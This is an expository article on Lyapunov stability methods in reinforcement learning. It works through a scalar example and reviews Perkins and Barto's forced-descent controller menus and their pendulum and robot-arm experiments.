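# Lyapunov stability methods in reinforcement learning, from Perkins and Barto to neural Lyapunov functions

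## Lyapunov functions, regions of attraction and reinforcement learning

A Lyapunov function is a scalar function of a system's state that is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step the system takes. Finding such a function proves that the system will settle at the target, without anyone having to compute its trajectories. Control engineers have long used this method on robot arms, ships, spacecraft and chemical plants. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, has no comparable guarantee, and since the early 2000s researchers have used Lyapunov functions to provide one.

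### Systems, policies and learning

A dynamical system consists of a state x and a rule for how the state changes. The state contains everything needed to predict what happens next, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. In discrete time the rule is x′ = f(x, u), where u is the control input and x′ is the next state. In continuous time the rule gives the rate of change, ẋ = f(x, u). A policy π maps the state to an input, u = π(x). Control engineers call the policy a controller, and reinforcement learning researchers usually call the input an action. Substituting the policy into the rule gives the closed loop, x′ = f(x, π(x)), in which the next state depends only on the current one. An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop stays unless disturbed, and by convention it is placed at the origin.

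A system with one state variable is enough to show most of what follows. Take x′ = 1.5x + x³ + u. With no input, every non-zero state grows by at least half at each step. The policy u = −x turns the system into the closed loop

x′ = x(0.5 + x²).

Close to zero, each step roughly halves the state, but farther out the cubic term dominates. From 0.5 the state goes to 0.375, 0.240 and 0.134, but from 0.8 it goes to 0.912, 1.21, 2.40 and then about 15. The boundary between starting states that shrink toward zero and those that grow lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and we will locate it with a Lyapunov function.

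A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a low total cost (or a high total reward), usually without knowing f. Each step incurs a stage cost r(x, u), and the total weights the cost k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The agent, meaning the program that learns, tries inputs, observes costs and adjusts its policy. This procedure does not ensure that the system stays under control during learning. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, listed the reasons: initial performance is often poor, exploratory actions can spoil a policy that already works, and performance need not improve steadily. Even after learning stops, one may not know whether the final policy works from every state.

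In the example, a small exploratory push can move the state out of the region of attraction. At x = 0.65, the policy u = −x would bring the state to about 0.60. If the agent adds an exploratory push of 0.15, the state lands at 0.75 instead, and from there the same policy drives it away permanently. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, wrote that reinforcement learning was rarely used on physical systems outside academia mainly because its algorithms reach optimal policies only in the long run, and the policies they try before then may break the machine. Reinforcement learning is now the standard way to make humanoid robots walk, but Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, still found stability analysis of the resulting policies lacking.

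### Lyapunov's conditions

For a discrete-time closed loop, a continuous function V is a Lyapunov function if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state x;
- V(x′) − V(x) < 0 for every state x other than 0.

The second line is the descent condition. In continuous time, the derivative of V along the motion replaces the difference, and the condition becomes V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0. V is usually pictured as energy. A ball rolling against friction keeps losing kinetic energy, so it will stop, though we may not know where.

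Descent yields more or less depending on how strictly it holds, and three properties are easy to run together:

- *Stability* means that trajectories starting close enough to the equilibrium remain close. In the precise form that Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, uses, for every distance ε there is a distance η such that any trajectory starting within η of the origin stays within ε of it forever.
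- *Asymptotic stability* adds that trajectories starting nearby converge to the equilibrium.
- *Boundedness* means only that trajectories stay inside some set. They may wander there indefinitely.

The discrete-time system x′ = −x is stable but not asymptotically stable, because the state flips sign forever and V = x² never changes. Many textbooks require only that the change in a Lyapunov function be "≤ 0" rather than "< 0". This weaker condition proves stability, but proving convergence takes an extra argument. In his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) works through the damped pendulum, whose energy changes at the rate −b times the squared angular velocity, where b is the damping coefficient. That rate is zero whenever the pendulum pauses at the top of a swing, but the pendulum still comes to rest because it can stay at zero velocity only at an equilibrium.

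With a disturbance, the state can stay bounded without converging to the origin. Suppose the running example also receives an unknown push of size at most 0.1 at each step. A state that starts within 0.5 of the origin is at most 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.475 away after one step, so it always stays within 0.5. But if the push is always +0.1, the state settles near 0.22 instead of zero.

### From one step to a region of attraction

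Level sets connect descent, which concerns a single step, to convergence, which concerns the infinite future. A level set is the set of states where V is at most some constant c. This connection holds when the level set is closed and bounded, V and the closed loop are continuous, and descent holds at every state in the set except the origin.

A trajectory that starts in the set stays in it, because V(x) ≤ c implies V(x′) < V(x) ≤ c, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

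We can prove convergence by contradiction. Along a trajectory, the values of V keep falling and cannot go below zero, so they approach some limit v. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay among states where V lies between v and c. On that closed, bounded set, the drop V(x) − V(x′) is continuous and always positive, so it has a smallest value m > 0. V would then fall by at least m at every step and eventually drop below v, which is a contradiction. Hence v = 0, and since V is zero only at the origin, the state converges to the origin.

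A region of attraction is a set that closed-loop trajectories never leave and in which they always converge. The theorem that Berkenkamp and colleagues start from therefore replaces a hard question about entire trajectories with a one-step check at each state in the level set. Descent on an arbitrary set of states does not show where trajectories end up, because a trajectory can leave the set while V is still falling and then reach states where V rises.

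In the running example, the candidate is V = x², where "candidate" means a function not yet shown to meet the conditions. The next value is V(x′) = x²(0.5 + x²)², which is below x² exactly when 0.5 + x² < 1, so descent holds exactly when x² < 0.5. Every level set with c < 0.5 is a region of attraction, and together these sets fill the interval |x| < √0.5 ≈ 0.707. Starting from 0.7, the first step multiplies the state by 0.99 and later steps shrink it faster. At ±√0.5 the state does not change, and beyond that it grows without limit, so the Lyapunov estimate matches the true boundary here. With several state variables, however, a level set of a particular V usually covers only part of the states that converge, and a different V may certify more of them.

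A common shortcut is to replace the system with its linear approximation at the equilibrium. In the example, the approximation is x′ = 0.5x, which is stable, so the origin of the original system is asymptotically stable too. But the approximation does not show the boundary at 0.707. Lyapunov functions are useful largely because they show how far from the equilibrium the system can start and still converge to it.

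### Control Lyapunov functions and the linear-quadratic regulator

So far the policy has been fixed, but a control Lyapunov function is defined before a policy is chosen. It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and from every state except the origin, at least one available input makes it decrease. In *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) write the decrease condition as min over u of W(f(x, u)) − W(x) < 0, where W is the control Lyapunov function. They find the condition appealing for learning because it turns the long-horizon goal of stabilizing a system into a one-step test.

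For x′ = 0.5x + x³ + u with unlimited inputs, x² is a control Lyapunov function everywhere, since some input cancels the growth at any state. Real motors have limits, however, and if |u| can be at most 1, some input reduces x² only when 0.5|x| + |x|³ < 1, which means |x| below about 0.835. Past that point no policy can bring the state back. The region of attraction under u = −x ends at |x| = 0.707, so a better policy could recover the states between 0.707 and about 0.835.

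Usually many inputs decrease the Lyapunov function. At x = 0.5, for example, any u between −1.375 and −0.375 lowers x². A designer can use this freedom to pursue a second objective, such as low cost, while still decreasing the function. Perkins and Barto trace this observation to Kalman and Bertram's 1960 survey. Their own agents pursue the second objective by switching among controllers that an engineer has designed to decrease the function.

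The best-understood way to pick a single policy is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It applies to linear dynamics, x′ = Ax + Bu, with the quadratic stage cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrices Q and R set the price of being away from the origin and of using the input. Without discounting, the optimal policy is linear, u = Kx, with

K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and P solves the Riccati equation

P = AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA + Q.

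The total cost from state x is xᵀPx. For the linear part of the example (A = 1.5, B = Q = R = 1), the formulas give P ≈ 2.63 and K ≈ −1.09. On the full nonlinear system, this policy gives x′ ≈ x(0.413 + x²). Its region of attraction is |x| below about 0.766, somewhat wider than under u = −x. LQR is often used like this, as a safe starting policy near the equilibrium.

### When a value function is a Lyapunov function

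Many reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate a candidate Lyapunov function, the value function V of a policy, which is the total cost that the policy will incur from each state onward. If the stage cost is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so is V, and it remains only to check that V decreases along trajectories.

Without discounting, the total cost from x is the cost of the current step plus the total cost from the next state, V(x) = r + V(x′). So V falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step, and it is a Lyapunov function wherever it is finite and continuous. In the example with r = x², the total cost is about 0.473 from x = 0.5 and about 0.223 from the next state, x′ = 0.375. The difference is 0.25, the cost of the step. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this to obtain a Lyapunov function for their pendulum experiments.

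Discounting changes the relation to V(x) = r + γV(x′), and rearranging gives

V(x′) − V(x) = ((1 − γ)V(x) − r) / γ.

V now decreases only if r > (1 − γ)V(x), meaning that the cost of the present step must exceed a fraction 1 − γ of the total discounted cost. At the border of the example, where x² = 0.5, the state never moves and incurs a cost of 0.5 at every step. With γ = 0.9 its total discounted cost is 5, so (1 − γ)V = 0.5 equals r and V does not fall. A finite discounted cost is therefore no evidence that the state is moving.

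A policy that is optimal for a discounted cost can still fail to stabilize the system. For the scalar system x′ = 2x + u with stage cost x² + u², Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) recall in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* that the optimal policy stabilizes the origin only if γ > 1/3. At γ = 0.2 the optimal input is about −0.62x, which gives the closed loop x′ ≈ 1.38x, so the state grows by 38 percent per step. The stage cost nearly doubles at each step, but discounting divides its weight by five, so stabilizing the state would add more to the total discounted cost than it would save.

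Conversely, a system can be stable even if its value function fails the descent test. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear system with two state variables whose optimal closed loop is unstable for γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable otherwise. The value function passes the test only for γ of about 0.97 or more, so between 0.12 and 0.97 the system is stable but its value function does not prove it. For linear systems, adding a suitable quadratic term to the value function gives a function that proves stability whenever the closed loop is stable.

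Long and colleagues also loosen the descent condition, requiring only that a weighted average of V over several future steps be below its current value. In their scalar example, an established method that adds a quadratic term and still requires V to decrease at every step certifies stability for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowers this bound to 0.623, and longer averages bring it closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

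Learned policies are not exactly optimal, but Westenbroek and colleagues give a sufficient condition for them to be stabilizing. Let Q(x) be the part of the stage cost that depends on the state. If the optimal value is at most C times Q(x), and the learned policy's value exceeds the optimal one by at most δ times Q(x), the policy is stabilizing whenever C + δ < 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The right-hand side is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The condition therefore allows worse policies when the discount factor is larger, but a larger discount factor also makes learning harder and requires more data.

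### Origins, and the search for a function

Aleksandr Lyapunov published the theory in 1892. Later mathematicians proved converse theorems, which show that for large classes of systems, stability implies that a Lyapunov function exists. The method spread slowly in the West. In *General approach to control theory based on the methods of Lyapunov*, Kalman and Bertram (1959) remarked that Russian engineers referred to it almost universally, while English-speaking countries had not used it because suitable translations were lacking. They published a two-part exposition a year later, and in *Control System Analysis and Design Via the “Second Method” of Lyapunov*, Kalman and Bertram (1960) extended the theorems to discrete time, the setting of most reinforcement learning.

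The converse theorems do not show how to find the function. For linear systems, solving a matrix equation gives one. For mechanical systems, total energy is a good first guess, and engineers have constructions for robot arms and walking robots. For small polynomial systems, software can search for functions made of sums of squares, though Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, note that this search fails beyond a few variables. They instead trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to propose formulas. It found Lyapunov functions for 10.1 percent of randomly generated polynomial systems, compared with 2.1 percent for the best existing technique. Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, use a language model to propose the form of the function and a convex optimization program to find the coefficients.

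No general method exists for finding Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems, and recent theorems show that part of this difficulty cannot be removed. In 1976 V. I. Arnold asked whether an algorithm could decide, from the coefficients of a polynomial system, whether its equilibrium is stable. In September 2026 Korda proved that no algorithm can. HeA computer checked the proof of the main theorem, and AI systems helped with the work. A month later, *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) extended the result to convergence from every starting state, for polynomial systems whose terms all have the same odd degree, three or more, in sufficiently many dimensions. Every stable system of this kind has a Lyapunov function of a known algebraic form, so a program that tries one degree after another will eventually find it.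 If the system is not stable, the search never ends, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will end.

Particular systems remain tractable, but someone has to supply a candidate Lyapunov function. It may be an engineer's energy function or a value function. In constrained Markov decision processes, where the expected total of a second cost must stay below a limit, the candidate can come from a policy already known to respect the limit. It may also be a neural network trained to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions, but proving that it does is a separate problem.

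## Perkins and Barto: learning to switch among controllers that descend

In Perkins and Barto's method, an engineer supplies a candidate Lyapunov function and a few controllers that each decrease it. At each step, the learning algorithm chooses one of these controllers rather than setting the control input directly, and it learns which to choose in each state. Because every controller decreases the same function, any sequence of choices brings the system to its target, regardless of what the algorithm has learned.

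In the earlier system x′ = 1.5x + x³ + u, an agent can now choose between two controllers, u = −x and the LQR policy u ≈ −1.09x. Both lower x² at every non-zero state within 0.707 of the origin. At x = 0.65, the first controller moves the state to about 0.60 and the second to about 0.54. If the agent explores by choosing between them at random, the state approaches the origin at least as fast as it would under the slower controller. Because the agent can choose only these two controllers, it cannot apply the exploratory push of 0.15 that earlier drove the state away for good.

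### Dividing control between a learner and a designed controller

Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, studied tasks in which a controller must bring a system into a target region at the lowest cost. They counted a system as stable if its state enters that region at some finite time with probability one. This differs from stability in Lyapunov's sense because it requires the state to reach the region but doesn't restrict what happens afterwards.

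Their controllers divide time into steps. At the start of each step the controller commits to one control law, a feedback rule that then runs continuously until the next step. The engineer provides a function L with upper and lower bounds on the region of interest, and at least one control law that lowers L by some fixed amount Δ or more in every step. The report describes three architectures, which it names StaRL, for "stable reinforcement learning":

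- *StaRL1* restricts the learner to actions that lower L by at least Δ in every step.
- *StaRL2* forbids the learner to raise L, but allows it to leave L unchanged. Before each step a random draw gives control to the learner with probability σ, which is below 1, and otherwise to the designed controller that lowers L by at least Δ.
- *StaRL3* uses the same random draw but lets the learner do anything within the system's input limits.

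One theorem covers all three architectures. If L has some fixed minimum chance of falling by Δ at every step, the state eventually enters the target region with probability one. The architectures differ greatly, however, in how long a bad learner can delay arrival. Suppose that L can be at most 20Δ above its lowest value, that σ = 0.5, and that the learner behaves as harmfully as the rules permit. Under StaRL1, the system still arrives within 20 steps. Under StaRL2, the learner can delay progress but not undo it, so the designed controller needs 20 turns, which take 40 steps on average. Under StaRL3, a single turn by the learner can send L back to its maximum, so the designed controller needs 20 turns in a row, and the average wait is about 2.1 million steps.

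StaRL1 and StaRL2 also suit tasks in which the system must stay near a point after reaching it. Under both, L never rises, so a system that enters a sublevel set of L stays in it, which StaRL3 does not guarantee.

Perkins and colleagues compared the architectures on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future cost of each action in each state. They ran 20 repetitions of 100,000 learning trials for each architecture at several values of σ. With σ at 0.99, StaRL1 and StaRL2 performed almost identically early in learning, and both were much faster than StaRL3. But by the end of learning, StaRL3 gave the shortest times in test trials without exploration, about 6 percent better than the designed controller alone.

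The least restricted learner thus performed worst at first and best by the end. To avoid choosing between early and final performance, the report proposes letting σ approach 1 as learning proceeds. The theorem still applies on each trial because σ is below 1, and the learner becomes unrestricted in the limit. But the worst-case arrival time grows without bound as σ approaches 1, so the guarantee also disappears in the limit.

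Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, make this kind of handover without a Lyapunov function. They assume a baseline controller that reaches a goal set and stays there with high probability. At each step, the system executes the learner's action if a learned estimate of future reward beats a benchmark from the same episode by a set margin. Otherwise, it executes that action only with a probability that shrinks as the episode continues, so the baseline tends to control the later steps. A schedule raises this probability between episodes until it equals 1 at every step, after which the learner acts alone. Under further assumptions, Bolychev and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that the final policy reaches the goal and stays there. The bound allows for some loss after the baseline is removed. In their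 experiments, the method reached the goal more often than the alternatives throughout training, including after the handover.

### Two theorems about arrival

The 2002 journal paper gets its guarantee from the design of the agent's set of actions, as StaRL1 does, and extends this approach to systems with random disturbances. It treats the agent as a black box, so the guarantee holds whether the agent is learning, exploring, following a fixed policy or choosing at random. This matters because Q-learning and some related algorithms can diverge when they use an approximate value function, so a proof that depended on their convergence would be of little use.

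Let T be a set of target states and L a function that is positive at every state outside T. Unlike the Lyapunov function in the opening section, L need not be continuous or equal zero at one particular state, and its conditions apply only outside T. But the descent condition is stricter, because each step must lower L by at least a fixed Δ > 0.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose that from every state s outside T, every available action leads either into T or to a state s′ with L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ. Then the system enters T within k = ⌈L(s)/Δ⌉ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

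Suppose the system has not entered T after k steps. Each step lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(s) − kΔ, which is zero or less. But L is positive everywhere outside T, so the system must have entered T within k steps.

Because every step either reaches T or lowers L by at least a fixed Δ, the state reaches T in a finite number of steps. If the decreases could keep shrinking, L might fall forever without the state reaching T. In the scalar example, let T be the states within 0.1 of the origin and let L = x². Starting from 0.5, every step under either controller lands in T or lowers x² by at least 0.02. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees that the state reaches T within 13 steps (0.25/0.02 = 12.5, rounded up). The state actually gets there within four steps, whichever controllers are chosen, because steps that start far from the origin lower x² by much more than 0.02.

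The theorem also gives a form of safety, since the state cannot leave the level set in which it began until it reaches T. The theorem still applies under bounded disturbances, as long as the worst of them cannot prevent the drop in the Lyapunov function. It does not cover what happens after the state reaches T, so the designer has to add a controller that holds the system there.

All the controllers the agent can choose from must lower the same Lyapunov function. It is not enough for each to stabilize the system on its own. Suppose one controller takes the state (x, y) to (2y, 0) and another takes it to (0, 2x). Either controller alone brings every state to zero in two steps. But an agent that alternates between them can go from (0, 1) to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling its distance from the origin at every step. Each controller has a Lyapunov function, x² + 8y² for the first and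 8x² + y² for the second, but no single Lyapunov function decreases under both.

In earlier work from the same university, *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1994), Singh, Barto and colleagues simulated a mobile robot that had to reach a goal quickly without touching the walls. They computed two harmonic functions over the floor plan. A harmonic function has no local minimum in the interior, so a robot that always moves downhill on it cannot get stuck before the goal. One function repels the robot from walls at right angles, and the other makes it run alongside them. At each state the learner chose how much weight to give each downhill direction.

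The mixture is safe for this problem. At a wall, one direction points away from the wall and the other runs parallel to it, so any blend of the two points away. In the interior, the mixture fails only where the two directions cancel exactly, which the program can check for. Singh and colleagues proved this for a robot that can change its velocity at will. If acceleration is limited, the mixture makes collisions less likely but does not rule them out. In one environment, the learner reached in 100 trials a level of performance that took an agent choosing raw accelerations more than 20,000 trials. That agent hit the walls over 200 times while learning, though its final policy was 6 percent better.

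Perkins and Barto acknowledge that this work is close to their own but point out that mixing two Lyapunov functions does not generally preserve the useful properties of either. They also credit Huber and Grupen, who in 1997 and 1998 used reinforcement learning to choose which of a robot's low-level controllers to activate, after removing unsafe combinations. That method keeps the robot safe, but a set of controllers that satisfies Theorem 1 also guarantees that the robot reaches its goal.

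When random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no action can guarantee that L decreases at every step. The second theorem therefore requires only some chance of a decrease.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose L is at most U outside T. Suppose also that at every step outside T, whatever has happened before, the agent chooses, with probability at least q, an action that has probability at least p of entering T or lowering L by Δ. Then the system enters T with probability 1, and the probability that it has not done so after k steps shrinks exponentially as k grows.

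To prove it, let n = ⌈U/Δ⌉. Any n successful steps in a row bring the system into T from anywhere, by the argument for Theorem 1, and the probability of such a run is at least (pq)ⁿ. If we divide time into blocks of n steps, the probability that each of the first m blocks contains an unsuccessful step is at most (1 − (pq)ⁿ)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

The proof depends on U, the upper limit on L. Without that limit, each failure could carry the system farther from T, and the number of successes needed to reach T would keep growing. For example, a system that moves one unit closer with probability 0.1 and one unit away with probability 0.9 has a fixed chance of descent at every step but may never return. Perkins and Barto acknowledge that a global bound on L is unusual in the theory of random systems. They leave the more common supermartingale conditions, which limit the average change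 in L, to future work.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Their first test problem is a pendulum of unit length and mass under unit gravity. Its angle θ from upright obeys θ̈ = sin θ + u, where u is the motor's torque. The motor can deliver a torque of at most 0.225 in either direction, less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it has to swing the pendulum back and forth, adding energy each time. The task is to bring the pendulum upright and nearly to rest as quickly as possible.

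The Lyapunov function comes from the mechanical energy,

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇²,

which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. If the energy is exactly 2 and the motor is off, the pendulum climbs towards the upright position and slows down as it approaches. So the controller only has to bring the energy to 2 and then switch the motor off. Perkins and Barto take L = 2 − E, the missing energy, and let T be the states with E = 2. Unlike the damped pendulum, which loses energy by itself, this one needs energy added, so it is the shortfall that decreases.

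The energy changes at the rate θ̇u, so torque in the direction of motion always adds energy. The obvious controller, which applies full torque in that direction, does not satisfy Theorem 1. At about 13 degrees from the vertical, full torque can exactly balance gravity. A pendulum almost at rest there hardly accelerates, so it gains almost no energy during the step, and no single positive Δ can serve as the minimum gain for all states.

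The modified energy-ascent controller solves this by halving the torque near the balance points whenever the pendulum moves slowly. The forces no longer cancel, so the pendulum either speeds up or quickly stops and reverses. Since its acceleration is never close to zero, its velocity cannot stay close to zero for a whole step. The energy gained in a step is at least the smallest torque applied times the angle travelled, so it has a positive minimum that does not depend on the starting state. The proof works for any maximum torque, and Perkins and Barto use full-strength and half-strength versions of the controller.

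In the experiments the agent chose a controller every second. It used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning, and picked an action at random 10 percent of the time. Each experiment consisted of 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials. After every learning trial came a test trial in which the agent neither learned nor explored. All trials began with the pendulum hanging at rest, and the simulation cut them off after 900 seconds. Four menus provided less and less help:

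- Experiment 1 offered only the two energy-ascent controllers.
- Experiment 2 added two constant torques, +0.225 and −0.225.
- Experiment 3 offered only the constant torques.
- Experiment 4 offered the constant torques and an LQR controller for the neighbourhood of the upright position.

In the first three experiments the motor switched off once the energy reached 2, but in Experiment 4 the agent had to steer all the way to the goal.

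| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 test trials that reached the goal | 100% | 96.0% | 82.4% | 50.4% |
| Mean time, first 10 learning trials | 25.4 s | 35.8 s | 62.1 s | 317 s |
| Mean time, first 10 test trials | 25.4 s | 70.7 s | 222 s | 584 s |
| Mean time, last 1,000 learning trials | 21.2 s | 21.0 s | 21.4 s | 22.3 s |
| Mean time, last 1,000 test trials | 21.0 s | 19.8 s | 19.5 s | 18.7 s |
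| Longest learning trial | 34.6 s | 80.9 s | 171 s | cut off |
| Longest test trial | 35.2 s | cut off | cut off | cut off |

Only the agent in Experiment 1 reached the goal in every trial, and its longest test trial took 35.2 seconds. It was also competent before training, averaging 25.4 seconds, compared with 24.83 seconds for the full-strength energy-ascent controller alone.

The agent in Experiment 2 had the same two controllers available, yet some of its test trials never reached the goal. An agent that repeatedly chooses the same constant torque can put the pendulum into a cycle that never reaches energy 2. Random exploration broke such cycles during learning, so every learning trial ended within 81 seconds, but nothing broke them in test trials. Giving an agent controllers that descend is therefore not enough to ensure that it reaches the goal if it can choose not to use them.

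Theorem 2 applies to the learning trials of Experiment 2, but it gives an extremely weak bound. L is at most 2 here, and the paper gives no value for Δ. If Δ were 0.1, the agent would need up to 20 descents in a row. Perkins and Barto set q to 0.1, the exploration rate. But an exploring agent picks evenly among four actions, only two of which are sure to add energy, so the guaranteed chance of a descent at each step is 0.05. The probability of success in a block of 20 steps is then at least 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶. With one-second steps, the bound would allow a wait of about 10²⁷ seconds, whereas the longest learning trial took 80.9 seconds. The theorem shows that the agent cannot be trapped forever, but only the simulation provides evidence that it reaches the goal in reasonable time.

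Forced descent made the final policy slower. In the last 1,000 test trials, the agent in Experiment 1 needed 21.0 seconds, 12 percent more than the 18.7 seconds of the agent in Experiment 4. Adding torque in the direction of motion is inefficient just before the pendulum turns around, because a slow pendulum gains little energy. It is better to push against the motion briefly, losing a little energy but turning around sooner and spending more time moving fast. The agent in Experiment 1 could only imitate this by switching to the half-strength controller near the turning points.

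Not all of the 12 percent is due to the descent condition. The agent in Experiment 4 could also keep accelerating the pendulum after its energy had reached 2 and brake it near the top, while the others had to coast. Experiments 1 and 2 used the same coasting rule and differed only in the added torques, so they give a cleaner comparison. The gap between them is 1.2 seconds, or about 6 percent.

The gap also vanishes when the agents keep exploring. In the last 1,000 learning trials, Experiments 1 to 3 averaged between 21.0 and 21.4 seconds, and Experiment 4 was the slowest at 22.3. A random action delays an agent only a little if every action makes progress, but delays it more if some actions undo earlier progress. On this problem, forced descent therefore did little or no harm to the performance of a machine that must keep learning while in use, and was a serious drawback only for a policy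 that engineers would train and then freeze.

The coasting phase depends on an exact model. A pendulum with energy slightly below 2 stops short of upright and falls back, and one with slightly more passes over the top. The simulation overshot this energy by about 0.0001, so the pendulum crossed the top at a speed of 0.014 and missed the goal set, whose radius is 0.01. Perkins and Barto therefore added a small braking torque proportional to the excess energy. A real pendulum, with friction and an imperfectly known mass, would need more correction.

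In Experiments 5 and 6, random disturbances push the pendulum's angle, and the agent has to keep it within 0.5 radians of upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. No controller can keep it there forever, because a large enough disturbance will eventually push it out. The disturbances will also eventually bring it back under any controller, so the formal guarantee both agents shared, that the pendulum would eventually return, was almost meaningless.

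The menus still made a large difference. In Experiment 5, every controller steered the pendulum's energy towards 2 whenever it was outside the upright zone, so the agent had to learn only what to do inside the zone. In Experiment 6, the agent chose among constant torques and had to learn everything. In the first test trial, the pendulum spent 468 seconds outside the zone in Experiment 5 and 922 in Experiment 6. Over the last 100 test trials, the figures were 193 and 203, and Perkins and Barto describe this difference as on the edge of statistical significance. On this problem, at least, the designed controllers did not make the final policy worse. In the worst test trials, the pendulum spent 635 seconds outside the zone in Experiment 5 and the full 999 in Experiment 6.

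### Moving a three-joint arm

The last four experiments use a simulated robot arm with three joints, whose state consists of three angles and three angular velocities. The agent must bring the arm from one of nine starting positions to rest in a fully extended horizontal position. The cost at each instant is the squared distance of the joint angles from the target plus the square of the torque beyond what it takes to hold the arm there.

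Constant torques, which had sufficed for the pendulum, were hopeless here. A menu with enough combinations for three joints would have been too long to learn from. A linear controller designed at the target worked only from a fairly small set of states around it. Perkins and Barto therefore used feedback linearization, a standard technique in robotics. The arm obeys

HΘ̈ = τ − V − G,

where Θ contains the joint angles, τ the motor torques and H the arm's inertia, while V and G are the forces due to its motion and to gravity. If the controller sets τ = Hu + V + G, everything cancels except Θ̈ = u. The arm then behaves like a simple linear system with a new input u, and LQR gives a controller that stabilizes it from every state.

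The cancellation has a price. The motors work against forces that could have helped to move the arm, and LQR minimizes u when the real effort is τ. The learning agent's cost function uses the actual torques, so the agent can recover some of the waste by choosing well among imperfect controllers. Five were available:

- A1 moves the arm to the target with a standard balance between speed and effort.
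- A2 does the same faster, and A3 more slowly.
- A4 and A5 move the arm to two other positions, with the outer links folded in. They never reach the target, but a folded arm takes less torque to swing around its first joint.

The LQR design for A1 also provides a quadratic function of the state that always falls under A1, and this function serves as L. The other four controllers do not always lower L, so Perkins and Barto use a rule to modify each one so that it does. At every instant, the rule applies the original controller if L is at least 0.1 and that controller would lower L at a rate of at least 0.1. Otherwise it applies A1. The rule works for any controller, even one that nobody has analysed, as long as A1 is available as the fallback.

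A1 and the four modified controllers form a set that satisfies Theorem 1, or Theorem 2 if random disturbances act on the joint angles. Experiment 7 used this set without disturbances, and Experiment 9 used it with them. Experiments 8 and 10 used the five original controllers instead. A "suite" in the table is nine trials, one from each starting position, and its cost is the average cost of those trials.

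| | Experiment 7: forced descent | Experiment 8: free choice | Experiment 9: forced descent, disturbances | Experiment 10: free choice, disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean test cost, first 10 suites | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Mean test cost, last 100 suites | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Mean learning cost, last 100 suites | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Costliest single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |
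| Longest test trial | 10.9 s | cut off | 12.4 s | cut off |

The highest cost in any single test trial was about 100 times as high without forced descent as with it. In the worst trial without it, the arm was probably thrashing about, because most of the cost must have come from torque. The simulation cut trials off after 250 one-second steps, and the joint-angle limits keep the distance part of the cost below about 30 per second, so distance can account for at most 7,400 of the total of 244,510. Perkins and Barto had proved that the arm's velocities stay bounded under any switching among all nine controllers, so preventing this behaviour required progress towards the target as well as bounded velocities.

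As with the pendulum, the unrestricted agent ended with the better policy. Its final mean test cost was 284, against 320 for the agent with forced descent. Both agents improved on A1 alone, which costs 434. Folding the arm moves some joints away from the target, which can raise L, and the descent rule then blocks the move even if it would save effort later. With exploration on, the agent with forced descent again did better, at 353 against 442, a wider margin than for the pendulum. Disturbances had little effect because they scale with the velocity of the joints and so die out as the arm comes to rest.

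The early averages for the unrestricted agents are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval around 2,219 extends 1,900 in either direction because a few disastrous trials dominate the mean. The difference in worst cases, which appears in every pair of experiments, is better evidence than any single average.

### What the designer has to know

Perkins and Barto used the exact equations of motion to build these menus. Feedback linearization requires H, V and G, and the rule that swaps in A1 requires a prediction of how fast L would fall under another controller. Perkins and Barto also needed a suitable L, and found one because engineers had long known how to use energy for pendulums and LQR for linearized arms. All ten experiments are simulations that run on the same equations used in the design, and the arm's equations leave out friction. The experiments show how forced descent affects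 learning, but they cannot show how well the guarantee holds when the model is inaccurate.

Perkins and Barto point out that if the equations are known, the agent can learn in simulation, where failures do no harm, so safety during learning matters little. Forced descent would still speed up early learning and guarantee that the final policy works. But safe learning on the real machine, the method's main advantage, is most valuable when the equations are unknown, and then the designer cannot build the menu of controllers this way.

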